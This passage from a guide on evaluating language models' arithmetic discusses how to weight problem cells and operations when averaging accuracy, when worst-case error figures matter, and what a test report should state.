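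Natural weighting is right when the tester wants to predict how often a model will be correct in a particular use and has evidence of the mix of problems there. Numbers drawn at random from a range don't provide that evidence. Without a particular use in mind, equal weights are easier to defend, because they keep good results on common kinds of problem from hiding a failure on rare ones. The tester must also choose whether to weight cells or operations equally. Equal weight per cell gives subtraction 56 percent of the total, because it has more cells. Equal weight per operation would reduce Chunk's lead to about 3.3 points.

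Neither average is enough if some errors do much more harm than others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. If a missing minus sign turns a debt into a credit, the shop may prefer Chunk even though only 2 percent of its answers are negative.

### What to report

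A report on such a test should state:

- the question, and which comparisons the tester planned before seeing results
- the exact model versions, who ran them, and how each splits numbers into tokens
- the range of numbers, the cells, the number of different problems in each, and any cells left out
- how many problems appeared in each operand order, and whether each pair appeared in both
- the full text of every template, with a score for each
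- the decoding and reasoning settings, the token limit and the tokens used
- the scoring rule, with separate counts of wrong, unreadable and unfinished replies
- the score for each main group, and the weights behind any overall score
- the paired difference between the models, its confidence interval and the number of clusters
- where to find the problems and the models' full replies
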